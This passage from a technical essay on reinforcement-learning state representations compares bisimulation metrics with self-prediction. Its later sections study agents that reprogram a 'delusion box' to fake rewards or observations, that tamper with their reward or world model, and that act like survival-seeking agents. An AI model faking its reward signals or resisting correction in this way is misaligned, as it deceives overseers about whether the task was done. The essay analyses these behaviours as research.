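where r is the expected reward under the policy, and x′ and y′ are next states drawn independently. One sampled pair gives an estimate, so there is no need for a transition model. But a state can now have a positive distance from itself, because two independent draws from the same state may differ. In the nine-state machine, two draws from t′ lead to different long-run rewards half the time, so u(t′, t′) = ½ × ½ × 2 = ½.

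| Pair of states | Bisimulation metric | MICo |
|---|---|---|
| s and s′ | ¼ | ¼ |
| s and itself | 0 | ¼ |
| s′ and itself | 0 | ¼ |

The same group's later work on kernels (similarity scores that behave like inner products) explains what these numbers measure. Subtracting half of each state's self-distance from u(x, y) gives the squared distance between two points in a vector space. For s and s′ this is ¼ − ⅛ − ⅛ = 0, so the corrected distance doesn't distinguish them.

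This follows from the definition of u(x, y), which expands into a discounted sum of the average reward differences between two independent runs at step 0, step 1 and so on. The sum depends on the distribution of rewards at each step separately and does not depend on correlations between steps. The same was true of the standard that the second section took from the theory of predictive processing.

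### Training an encoding to predict itself

Self-predictive methods don't compare pairs of states. They train a network g to predict the next encoding from the present one and the action, usually together with a network R̂ that predicts the reward:

self-prediction loss = ‖g(φ(x), a) − φ̄(x′)‖²,
reward loss = (R̂(φ(x), a) − r)².

The bar means the target comes from a copy of the encoder that the update does not change. Some methods predict a distribution and maximise the probability of φ̄(x′) under it. DeepMDP uses both losses alongside ordinary reinforcement learning.

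The self-prediction loss is flawed on its own because an encoder that gives every image the same numbers predicts its own next output perfectly. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) therefore consider self-prediction only in combination with something that ties the encoding to the task, such as the reward loss. If merged states have the same expected reward for every action and the same probability of leading to each next encoding, the merging is a bisimulation. Used this way, self-prediction trains towards the same standard as the original bisimulation metric.

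The best values can replace the reward loss. If the encoding z determines the best value Q(z, a) of each action and also predicts itself, the expected reward is

Q(z, a) − γ · E[ maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′) ].

In the nine-state machine, t₂ has a value of 3 and leads to u₂, which has a value of 4, so the reward at t₂ must be 3 − ½ × 4 = 1. Ni and colleagues used the fact that values and transitions determine rewards to design an algorithm that adds only a self-prediction loss to ordinary reinforcement learning.

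Predicting the mean of the next encoding minimises squared error, so an encoder trained with squared error can merge s and s′, which a bisimulation must keep apart. Suppose the encoder outputs each state's value, which is 1.25 for both s and s′. From s, the next encoding is 2 or 3 with equal probability, and from s′ it is always 2.5. The means are equal, so the same prediction minimises the error for both states, and the encoding also determines every reward. Predicting the full distribution of the next encoding prevents this merging.

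### What each objective keeps

Ni and colleagues also consider encoders of whole histories, for agents that can't see the state. Their three main classes are nested, so an encoder that meets the condition in one row of this table also meets those in the rows above it.

| The encoding determines | Histories with the same encoding agree on |
|---|---|
| The best value of each action | Those values |
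| The expected reward and the distribution of the next encoding | Expected rewards under every future action sequence |
| The expected reward and the next observation, with an encoder that updates itself step by step | The probabilities of all observations under every future action sequence |

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the first row, which is close to value equivalence. The second row is self-prediction with rewards. In the third, the encoder must compute each new encoding from the old one, the action and the observation. Two histories with the same encoding then belong to the same causal state. This third objective corresponds to equality under every policy when observations count as output, so an agent trained on it must also predict the film.

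The table gives the minimum an encoding must keep. An encoder that copies the whole image also satisfies self-prediction, because the image determines the reward and the distribution of next images. An encoder that perfectly fits the original bisimulation metric cannot keep the extra detail, because it must give states at distance 0 the same encoding. In practice, self-prediction still discourages the encoder from keeping random noise, which no network can predict, but it puts less pressure on the encoder to drop a film whose next frame follows from the current one.

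The reward determines what the metric discards. Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder on a walking robot, froze it, and found that new policies could use it to learn to stand and to run. They expect the same encoder to fail if the new task is to pick up objects, because the objects had no effect on the reward for walking. Two images that differ only in whether a cup is within reach are at distance 0 under the walking reward. If the encoder merges them, a policy that sees only the encoding cannot tell whether the cup is there. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding such information could lead to unsafe decisions in new situations. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) proposes grouping states by what the agent can control instead of by reward, which would preserve information about the cup if the robot can move it.

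### Which part of the training helps

Most methods that use a bisimulation metric also use self-prediction and some form of normalisation, so their scores alone don't show which part helps. Luo and colleagues compared five of these methods with SAC and DeepMDP on tasks from the DeepMind Control suite. The agent receives the robot's state as numbers in 20 of the tasks and sees images in the other 14. As distractions, they added random numbers to the state or put still pictures, videos or random pixels behind the robot. The study covered 370 configurations, with up to 12 training runs for each task and distraction.

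SimSR, which measures the angle between encodings and also uses self-prediction, did best on most of the state-based tasks, and RAP did best on most of the image-based ones. DBC was consistently the worst. SAC and DeepMDP, which have no metric loss, did well in both settings. Random pixels were the hardest distraction. Greyscale videos, which earlier papers normally used, were not much harder than a plain background.

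RAP's success is weak evidence that metric learning helps, because its published settings give the angle between encodings a weight of only one millionth. Luo and colleagues note that this almost disables metric learning.

They then tested *layer normalisation*, which rescales the numbers in each encoding to a common mean and spread, on six state-based tasks with strong noise. The scores below are averages over the six tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000.

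| Method | Metric loss | Self-prediction | Average score | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | no | yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | yes | yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC with capped encodings | yes | yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | yes | no | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | yes | 776 | 772 |

Layer normalisation more than doubled DeepMDP's average score and brought it level with SimSR, which already normalises its encodings in another way. On the hardest of the finger-turning tasks, DeepMDP rose from 168 to 926. The comparison with DBC is the most informative because DBC uses the same self-prediction and reward losses as DeepMDP and adds a metric loss. With layer normalisation, DBC scored 478 points less than DeepMDP on average. Removing self-prediction from a version of SimSR greatly reduced its performance. These results call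 for some caution because Luo and colleagues kept hyperparameters that earlier researchers had tuned for images.

Scores also depend on how well the policy learns, so Luo and colleagues measured the encoders directly. For each observation, they made a *positive* example with the same robot state but different noise, and drew a random *negative* example from the agent's experience. If P and N are the average distances from an observation's encoding to the encodings of its positive and negative examples, the *denoising factor* is (N − P)/(N + P). It is 1 for an encoder that ignores the noise completely and 0 for one that places both kinds of example equally far from the observation on average. With P = 1 and N = 4, it is 0.6.

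A SAC agent collected the data for training a separate encoder, which had no influence on the agent. An encoder trained only on a metric loss filtered out some of the noise, but less than one trained only on self-prediction. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no improvement. MICo's denoising factor stayed low, as expected, because its distance between a state and itself isn't 0. These results concern noise that changes at random at every step, which is the kind that self-prediction most discourages an encoder from representing.

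The gains that earlier papers credited to bisimulation metrics therefore seem to come mostly from self-prediction and normalisation. In 2021, Tomar and colleagues had already reported that a simple baseline with reward prediction and self-prediction outperformed DBC on six image-based tasks with distractions.

Researchers are still developing the metrics. *PAMD* (2026) reports that a partly learned distance function improves control from images. It also warns that a flexible distance function can fit the training target by itself, so that the encoder learns little. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) applies the on-policy metric to exploration, and *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) combines bisimulation with a form of self-prediction.

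### Tasks on which the exact standards agree

The two exact standards coincide on these tasks, so even a clear winner in these comparisons would not favour one standard over the other. The physics simulator behind the DeepMind Control suite is deterministic, so the robot's state and action fix the reward and the next state, and the distractions affect neither. As the second section noted, states of a deterministic machine that give the same outputs under every action sequence are also bisimilar.

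The experiments also do not test hidden states. Luo and colleagues assume that each observation determines the state, and Zhang and colleagues approximate this by giving the agent several recent images at once. An agent that had to remember a signal, or infer which face of a boxed coin is up, would need an encoder that takes histories as input.

A version of the nine-state machine with a picture for each state would distinguish the objectives, because they differ in whether they allow s and s′ to share an encoding. Researchers would have to measure the encodings directly, because the agent's scores would not show the difference.

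## An agent that can falsify its own observations

In the experiments on learned encoders, the agent could change its reward only by doing the task. An agent that acts in the physical world may be able to tamper with its own sensors. Its observations are then no longer reliable evidence that it has done the task, and what its designers care about may not appear in its history at all.

### The delusion box

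*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a device called a *delusion box* that sits between the environment and the agent's sensors. Each action has two parts, a command for the environment and a program d for the box. If the environment sends out o, the agent observes d(o). At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to report a perfect score whatever happens in the environment.

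Ring and Orseau considered four versions of AIXI, which differ in what gives them utility.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward in each observation | Yes, to set every reward to 1 |
| Goal seeker | Observations that meet a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction seeker | Each correct prediction of the next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
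| Knowledge seeker | Observations that rule out as many environments as possible | Not consistently |

Suppose the reinforcement learner thinks a box exists with probability P, and expects an average reward of r̄ per step if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Leaving it alone gives at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent earns the maximum reward in every environment without a box. The agent therefore prefers to use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 1/2, this happens when the agent is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

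The goal seeker's utility halves with every step of delay. If honest work would reach the goal in ten steps and faking the observations takes three, the agent prefers the box once P exceeds 2³/2¹⁰, or 1/128. The prediction seeker makes more errors in a complicated environment than in a simple one. It becomes confident that there is a box before it has learned the environment behind it, then switches to a sequence it can predict perfectly.

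The knowledge seeker gains little from the box, because its own program determines what the box shows. Every environment with a box predicts those observations equally well, so the agent can't use them to rule out any of these environments. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an agent that already knows the true environment, and expect one that is still learning to behave similarly. They argue for all four results but don't prove them rigorously.

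The reinforcement learner can fake its reward without changing its other observations, but the goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the real environment. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can overwrite the agent's program. In a simple version, the reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival, because only a change to the program that keeps the box running can lower its reward.

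If an agent's utility depends only on its observations, equality under every policy accounts for everything the agent values. This is a problem because the agent values a genuine observation and an identical fake equally, so nothing that happens behind the box gives it a reason not to use the box.

A history also records actions, including the programs sent to the box, so a utility over complete histories can penalise their use. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates this with a small grid in which the agent should push a diamond into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares and can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, it is possible to write a reward function that rewards the agent only as long as its history matches that policy. In the grid, this function rewards an agent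 that steps up, steps right and then stops. The paper concedes that this is impractical, since anyone who could write such a reward function could more easily program the policy.

### Utility over the states of a model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that the agent first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the model's hidden states. After a training period, the agent picks the model q that maximises P(h | q) · 2^(−length of q), where h is the history so far. A utility W(h, z) then assigns a number to the history together with the sequence z of hidden states. The agent can't see z, so it averages over the possibilities:

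u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · W(h, z).

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains a bit that it redraws at random every fourth step. The agent has to guess the bit one step ahead, and its sensor shows the bit unless the agent overrides the sensor. If the agent stops overriding before the environment redraws the bit, the sensor returns to the value it showed before. The agent therefore learns a model in which the bit and the sensor reading are separate variables, and its utility depends on the bit.

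An agent that watches the sensor guesses correctly on three of every four steps and half the time on the fourth, for an average utility of 0.875. An agent that keeps the override on has an average utility of 0.5. Agents of this kind avoid deluding themselves because they do better when they know the hidden state, and they can learn it only through their sensors.

This protection is limited by how much the agent needs information. In the example, the agent has to look only once per cycle, just after the environment redraws the bit. Overriding the sensor on the other three steps neither helps nor hurts it. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model places no extra value on further observations.

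The designer also has to specify the goal before the agent has learned the model. Hibbard suggests specifying it with descriptions that an algorithm can match to parts of the model, such as "John Smith is healthy". If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or has to keep learning. If the model is wrong, the results can be worse than self-delusion. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry his hair with it.

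An agent with this kind of utility might tamper with its model instead of its sensors. Suppose its present model represents 90% confidence that the environment is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function gives more reward when the first number is high. A later model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that foresees this may have a reason to preserve its present model. An agent that plans as if its present model will guide all its later actions has no reason to influence the model, provided the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the environment only through the agent's actions.

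The agent may still fail at its task, because success also requires a reward function that interprets the beliefs correctly and observations that reveal progress at least sometimes. The grid meets the second requirement, because the agent's view is clear at the start and trying to add a fifth picture removes all the pictures.

A belief contains only information that is already in the history, so, as the paper notes, rewards based on beliefs can capture only tasks that rewards based on histories can also capture. Hibbard's formula shows this directly, because the hidden states matter only for calculating its result u(h), which is a function of the history. Once u is fixed, the result from the first section applies, so policies have the same ranking in any two environments that are equal under every policy.

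### Equal predictions, different contents

The value of u(h) depends on which model the agent uses. Suppose the agent owns a sealed box that nobody can ever open. In one model the box contains a diamond, and in the other a piece of glass. Experiments can estimate some hidden rewards, but not the contents of this box. The models are equal under every policy, so P(h | q) is the same for both after any history. Hibbard's rule will therefore always choose the shorter program, and whether the agent believes it owns a diamond will depend on the programming language.

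Averaging over both models doesn't solve this. For AIXI, moving weight between two equivalent programs didn't change the expected reward of any policy, but it can change a policy's expected utility when utility depends on hidden states. If a diamond is worth 1 and glass is worth 0, an agent offered 1/2 for the box should refuse when the diamond model has 2/3 of the weight and accept when it has 1/3, and no observation will ever change these weights.

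In a thought experiment from AI alignment research, an agent is meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which is carbon atoms each bonded to four others. AIXI can't have this goal, because its programs predict camera images and nothing in them is labelled as carbon. Suppose the designers restrict the agent to models made of classical atoms, so that it can count the carbon. It then sees the results of quantum experiments. The best remaining explanation is a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the camera. This model may predict every observation as well as the true physics does. But the only carbon the agent can identify in it is outside the simulation, so the agent may try to make diamonds there and ignore the world its designers live in.

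People's goals have the same structure. *The Pointers Problem* describes human values as a function of *latent variables*, the parts of a person's model of the world that they infer rather than observe. For example, someone can care about the happiness of a stranger they will never meet, and want the stranger to be happy rather than just believe that the stranger is. Someone can also care about the happiness of ghosts, even though nothing in the world corresponds to that variable.

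An AI meant to help such a person may make wrong predictions if it uses the person's model, but a better model may not contain the variables the person values. A reply below the post proposes that the AI use the person's prior beliefs as well as their utility function, since this maximises expected utility from the person's point of view. If the person trusts the AI's better model, an AI with the person's prior would trust it too. This settles whose probabilities to use, but the AI still has to find the valued variables in the better model.

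de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tried to do this by matching the hidden states of the old and new models. The match consists of two maps, φ from new states to old ones and another in the opposite direction, and each can divide a state's probability among several others. A good match lets each model simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one should be able to translate the state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate back. De Blanc describes this criterion as a combination of bisimulation and Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

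In his example, the agent thinks it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple search for the best pair of maps gave this translation:

| Cell in the new model | Matching cells in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
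| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, probability about ½ each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right end of the new corridor therefore gets a utility of 1 and the other cells get 0, which seems sensible. But if the goal had been to stand in cell 2 of the old corridor, cell 3 of the new one would have got a utility of about 1/2, and it isn't obvious that the agent should want this.

De Blanc says that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends of the corridor, but the new middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28. He calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models.

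### What a goal about hidden states requires

None of these works specifies how similar two models must be for an agent with a goal about hidden states to swap one for the other. The answer below is an argument from the definitions, not a published theorem.

Let M be a hidden-state model of an interaction with a fixed number of steps, and let W(h, z) again be the utility of a complete history and a sequence of hidden states. If the policy can't read the hidden states, it contributes the same factor π(h) for every z, and the rest of the probability is the environment's factor M(h, z). The joint probability of a history h and a utility u is therefore

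J(h, u | π, M) = π(h) · Σ M(h, z), summing over every z for which W(h, z) = u.

The expected utility of π is the sum of u · J(h, u | π, M) over all histories and utilities. If two models give the same J under every policy, each policy has the same expected utility in both, so an expected-utility maximiser can use either. This condition is equality under every policy, with utility treated as an extra output recorded at the end, where the agent can't see it. Since the policy again contributes a separate factor, checking all fixed action sequences is enough.

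An even weaker condition is enough for an expected-utility maximiser. Two models that are equal under every policy only need the same *average* utility after each history, because π(h) cancels and so the probability of z given h doesn't depend on the policy. The full joint distribution matters if the agent also dislikes variance. Such an agent would prefer a certain utility of 1/2 to an even chance of 0 or 1.

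The joint condition is still weaker than bisimulation. Suppose a jeweller fills the sealed box with a diamond or with glass, depending on a fair coin toss. The agent sees only the closed box before it must choose whether to keep it or sell it for a utility of 0.4. The jeweller may toss the coin before or after the agent chooses. In both cases, keeping the box gives utility 1 or 0 with equal probability, and selling it gives 0.4. The joint distribution of history and utility is therefore the same, and the agent should keep the box either way.

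The two models are not bisimilar if utility counts as an output, because they differ in when the coin lands, as in the guessing game.

It matters that utility counts as an output, because bisimulation as the first section defined it compares only observations. All these boxes look the same forever, so it would group them together. It would also include the box of a third jeweller who always packs glass, even though the agent should sell that box. Ordinary bisimulation can therefore be too *loose* for a goal about hidden states.

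The joint condition is no longer enough if the agent's policy can read the hidden state, or if the value the agent assigns to a state isn't linear in the outcome probabilities. Let p be the probability that the box will end up with a diamond, given the hidden state at the moment of choice. Someone who enjoys suspense might value that moment at 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the two outcomes are equally likely and 0 when either is certain.

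| Agent | Best value, early toss | Best value, late toss |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a diamond and can't see inside | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wants a diamond and looks inside before choosing | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Wants only that the outcome is still open when it chooses | 0 | 1 |

With the early jeweller, the agent that looks inside keeps diamonds and sells glass, so it gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 on average. It can't do this with the late jeweller, because there is nothing to see yet when it looks.

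The lover of suspense is an exception only if W leaves out suspense. The hidden state records whether the jeweller has tossed the coin, so W could give a utility of 1 to "not yet tossed", and the joint distributions would then differ. But the designer has to think of this in advance. Bisimulation with utility as an output preserves these chances without anyone listing them, because bisimilar states give every future sequence of outputs the same probability. If the agent values its own uncertainty instead of the chance in the world, the jewellers are again the same to it, because with either one it thinks a diamond has probability 1/2 when it chooses.

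A third reason to require more than the joint condition is that an agent may need to carry its utility over to a new model whose states have no utilities yet. The joint condition compares two models whose states already have them. If the models are equal under every policy, the agent can avoid the problem by using the old model to calculate u(h) and the new one to predict. But agents usually change models because the new one predicts better. Suppose the agent in de Blanc's corridor starts at the left end and moves right three times. Under the old model, it must now see the right end, but it sees that it is still between the ends. The old model gives this history a probability of 0, so Bayes' rule can't supply a belief over the old states, and the agent needs some way to match the states themselves.

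### Checking a match one step at a time

Bisimulation is a practical way to do this matching when the new model is an exact redescription of the old one, such as a smaller version of the same simulation. One pools the states of both models and applies the one-step refinement from the second section, using observations instead of rewards. Once no group needs splitting, a new state can take its utility from the old states in its group.

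This works if every new state has an old state in its group and all old states in the same group have the same utility. We can then treat the utilities as outputs without splitting any group. If the two models' starting states are in the same group and W depends only on the history and these utilities, then by the induction in the first section, the models give the same joint distribution of outputs and utilities under every policy. This also holds for policies that depend on which group the state is in.

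If a group contains old states with different utilities, the check shows that observations can't determine which utility the new state should have. The sealed box is an example. De Blanc requires his maps to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their states' labels. If "diamond" and "glass" never lead to different observations or behave differently in any other way, the structure can't determine which new state is the diamond, so the designer has to specify it.

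Each step of the check concerns one action and one transition, so someone who changes part of a model can see which conditions the change affects. The joint condition, however, concerns whole histories. For finite machines whose states already have utilities, one could treat each step's utility as an output and compare the output probabilities using the polynomial-time linear algebra from the second section. This test would accept more pairs of models than bisimulation does, including the two jewellers, but it only compares two starting states and doesn't show which old state a new one corresponds to.

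Models of the physical world will rarely pass the exact check. The corridors with four and five cells fail it because they predict different observations, and an old theory of physics and its successor would too. In such cases, de Blanc's approximate matching is closer to what the agent needs, though he gives no bound on how much utility the agent could lose from an imperfect match.

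## Rewards that are not perceived but can be measured

De Blanc had to match the states of two models because the agent's utility was defined on the states of only one. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, removes this need by making the reward depend only on how the environment would respond to the agent's actions. Every hidden-state model determines those responses, so the same reward applies to all of them.

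The agent need not perceive this reward. In one of Kosoy's examples, Alice lives in Dominica and gives money to a charity that prevents malaria in Africa. She may never see the result, but one could measure the existence and well-being of the people she helps. If her utility depended only on her observations, she would value a convincing letter of thanks as much as a life saved. If it could depend on any hidden state, she could also care about differences that no evidence bears on. Kosoy allows the goals in between, which concern facts that one could measure by some experiment, even if the agent seldom performs it.

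### A reward that no experiment can reveal

Unrestricted hidden rewards cause problems for an agent that has to learn. Suppose an environment has a starting state with reward 1/2, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. The agent has two actions and always receives the same blank observation. It considers two hypotheses, T₊ and T₋.

| Action, from any state | Next state under T₊ | Next state under T₋ |
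|---|---|---|
| a₊ | good | bad |
| a₋ | bad | good |

The agent knows the reward of each state, and no mistake is permanent because it can reach the good state from anywhere. It should always take a₊ if T₊ is true and a₋ if T₋ is true, but the blank observations give no evidence about which is true, so the two hypotheses are equal under every policy.

No learner can do well under both T₊ and T₋. The observations are the same under either hypothesis, so a policy takes each action equally often. Each action earns a reward of 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, so a policy that averages 0.9 per step under T₊ averages 0.1 under T₋.

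*Regret* is the difference between the total reward an agent can expect and the total it could expect if it knew the true hypothesis from the start. If the hypotheses are equally likely and γ = 0.9, every policy has an expected discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. An agent that knew the true hypothesis would expect 0.5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5, so the regret is 4.5 for every policy.

One could replace the hidden reward with its expected value given the history, as Hibbard's formula for u(h) does. Kosoy shows that this preserves the expected utility of every policy but not the regret. In the example, the expected reward is 1/2 after every history, so the informed agent also gets 5 and the regret disappears. The learner still doesn't know which action is good, but the new calculation compares it with an agent that knows and ignores that knowledge when it works out the reward.

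Kosoy likens this reward to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition doesn't affect how the world behaves. The proposed remedy attaches rewards to observable consequences instead of to the labels of a model's states.

### Environments as points in a square

An *instrumental state* specifies how the environment would respond to any future actions. An instrumental state for n steps gives the probability of each observation after each action, and then an instrumental state for the remaining n − 1 steps. Kosoy proves that two instrumental states are identical if they give the same distribution over histories under every policy. The space of instrumental states is therefore the space of all environments, where environments that are equal under every policy count as one. The causal states in the earlier section on simulated worlds are the instrumental states that a particular environment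 can reach.

With one step, two actions and two observations, this space is a square. In the earlier example of the child who can ask one parent about its career, let x be the probability that the mother would answer "banker" and y the probability that the father would. Each environment is a point (x, y), and both answers are certain at the four corners. As before, BD means the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor".

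A fair coin toss between BB and DD gives parents who always agree. Whichever parent the child asks, the answer is "banker" with probability 1/2, so this lottery lies at the centre of the square. A fair toss between BD and DB gives parents who always disagree, and it lies at the centre too. The two lotteries share no corner, but every policy gives the same distribution of answers under both.

Kosoy requires the reward to treat them alike. A mixture of instrumental states behaves exactly like a lottery between them, and a lottery should be worth its expected value. The reward R must therefore be *affine*, which means that it respects mixtures:

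R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = p · R(μ) + (1 − p) · R(ν).

On the square, this requires R(BB) + R(DD) = R(BD) + R(DB).

| Reward | BB | BD | DB | DD | Toss between BB and DD | Toss between BD and DB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the mother would say "banker" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Share of parents who would say "banker" | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 1 if the parents would agree | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

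The reward for agreement fails the test because agreement, like the correlated coins of several agents in one environment, is a relation between two outcomes, and the child sees only one of them. If the child could ask both parents in turn, it could measure their agreement, and a reward on two-step environments could depend on it.

The difficulty comes from having a choice of actions. When there is only one action, an instrumental state is a probability distribution over sequences of observations, and it can be written as a mixture of deterministic sequences in only one way.

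In the guessing game, after the wait, state H of the early-toss machine is the corner where guessing heads wins and guessing tails loses. State T is the opposite corner, and state N of the late-toss machine is the centre. An affine reward respects mixtures, so it gives N the average of the rewards at H and T, and the expected reward is the same whether the coin falls early or late. The same argument works after any history for any two hidden-state models that are equal under every policy. An agent with an affine reward on instrumental states can therefore use either model, even if they aren't bisimilar. The argument doesn't cover the suspense lover from the previous section, whose reward, 4p(1 − p), is not affine in p.

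### An experiment for every reward

Theorem 1 connects these rewards with experiments. An experiment is a policy that can choose to stop and does so with probability 1 in every environment. The agent then gives the history a score within fixed limits. Kosoy proves that the expected score is always a continuous affine function of the initial instrumental state. Conversely, every continuous affine reward between 0 and 1 equals the expected score of some experiment with scores between −2 and 2. A single score from that experiment is an unbiased estimate of the reward, though it may be far from the reward's actual value.

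Suppose the child's reward is ¾x + ¼y. The child can ask its mother with probability ¾ and its father with probability ¼, and score 1 for "banker" and 0 for "doctor". The expected score then equals the reward. Kosoy's proof for a fixed number of steps works the same way, choosing each action with a probability proportional to how much the reward can vary with the response to it.

If the number of steps is unlimited, the reward in the proof is the sum of an estimate from the first few steps and ever smaller corrections from later ones. The agent picks at random which part to measure and scales the score to compensate for the probability of picking it. For example, in an environment with one action, the reward might be 1/2 times the probability that the next observation is a 1, plus 1/4 times the probability that the one after it is a 1, and so on. The agent tosses a coin until it lands heads,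 counts the tosses, waits that many steps and reports the last observation. The experiment takes two steps on average, even though the reward depends on infinitely many observations.

Continuity rules out rewards that depend heavily on the distant future. For example, the probability that a 1 ever appears is affine but not continuous. For the first 999,999 steps, an environment whose first 1 comes at step one million matches an environment that only ever produces 0s, yet their rewards differ by 1. No experiment that is certain to stop can measure such a reward.

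Kosoy gives an example of how an agent would pursue a reward it can measure but seldom perceives. The agent wants there to be paperclips inside a closed box. Levers outside the box control manipulators that can shape scrap metal, while mice run around inside and disturb the work. Sounds from the box reveal a little about what is happening. The agent can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the manipulators move chaotically and ruins whatever they have made.

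The current reward is the number of paperclips the agent would see if it opened the shutter now. The agent should look occasionally to learn which lever movements work. But it must leave the shutter closed most of the time to make and keep paperclips, so it never sees most of what it values.

This kind of reward can also remove the agent's incentive to use a delusion box it can reprogram, because the experiment can begin by switching off the false display. It does not protect against a fake that no later action could expose, because the fake and the real thing are then the same instrumental state.

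### The cost of measuring

Kosoy also proves a limit on regret for an agent that sees the state of its environment but doesn't know the transition probabilities. A reward can be hidden even in this setting. Suppose a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It sees which balls are gold and where they are, but it doesn't know whether gold or silver is heavier until it performs an experiment. The state it sees doesn't reveal the reward, which is determined by the unknown transition probabilities.

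As the discount γ approaches 1, the average regret per step is at most a constant times

∛[(τ + t)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))].

Here t is the longest expected duration of the reward experiment, over all states and environments. Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee that t is finite, but Kosoy proves that it is for rewards whose dependence on later steps shrinks fast enough. τ measures how much the starting state can affect the total reward in the long run. It must also be finite, which excludes *traps*, mistakes the agent can't recover from. D₁ and D₂ measure how varied the possible reward functions are.

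The proof in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* uses a form of Thompson sampling. The agent draws a hypothesis, follows it for a random length of time, and runs the reward experiment before drawing again.

A rough calculation explains the cube root. Suppose the agent cares about roughly N = 1/(1 − γ) steps and runs a short experiment every T steps. The experiments take up about 1/T of its time, so it loses about 1/T of reward per step by running them. It completes N/T experiments, and since errors shrink with the square root of the number of measurements, it loses about another √(T/N) per step to its remaining uncertainty. The two losses are equal when T is about ∛N. With a million steps, the agent should measure about every hundred steps, and its regret per step is around 1/100. If it saw the reward at every step, the usual square-root bound would give around 1/1,000.

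Kosoy warns that the cube-root formula leaves out a term that shrinks faster but may be large in practice. This term depends on how varied the possible transition probabilities are, and a realistic model may have a vast number of states.

Without scheduled experiments, an agent may see no reason to measure its reward. Many learning algorithms explore through optimism, assuming that uncertain actions are as good as the evidence allows. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) points out that when some rewards are unobservable, optimism can lead an agent to settle for worse behaviour without resolving its uncertainty. In the shuttered box, opening the shutter destroys paperclips under every hypothesis, so an agent that always follows the best plan under its most favourable hypothesis might never look. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues,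 2024) studies learning problems in which the agent can't always observe its reward.

### Results after the agent's death

Some goals give an agent reason to sacrifice itself. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its body. The formalism cannot directly represent such a sacrifice because it assumes that the agent acts and observes forever.

One way to represent death is to give the agent a special observation at every step after it dies and never before. All deaths then lead to the same instrumental state, which has a fixed reward c whether or not the person survived. Suppose that while the robot functions, each step is worth 1 if the person is alive and 0 otherwise. No value of c then makes the robot sacrifice itself only when this saves the person. If c is 0, dying to save the person is no better than standing by while the person is killed.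 If c is 0.9, the robot will sacrifice itself to save the person, but it will also destroy itself after failing to save them.

Kosoy considers letting the agent become a "ghost" that still receives observations of the real world but whose actions have no effect. A preference for simple hypotheses might even lead the agent to believe that this will happen. For example, if a camera shows the agent a room, a simple program that predicts the video may keep doing so after the agent has shut down. Whether the person survives would then affect the agent's observations, so the reward could depend on it. Kosoy calls this construct very fragile and doubts that it would guarantee reasonable behaviour. The agent can't test while it is alive whether it will receive observations after death, so the strength of its belief would depend on its prior.

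Death is also usually a trap, and the regret bound excludes traps. If the designer gives up the guarantee of learning and asks only that the agent maximise expected utility under its prior, there can be many "dead" states that look the same but have different rewards. The robot can then value the person's survival. But Kosoy considers this standard too weak, because it guarantees nothing in any particular environment, and also too strong, because computing the best policy is intractable.

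Kosoy instead favours an external advisor who knows which actions are traps and can act for the agent. The rewards of dead states could then be arbitrary, while those of living states would still depend only on the instrumental state. The agent would also need a safe way to measure its reward. If the advisor's choices fitted a reward that favoured shutting the agent down, the agent would help with its own shutdown. Kosoy finds it plausible that one could prove a regret bound under these assumptions but leaves the proof to future work.

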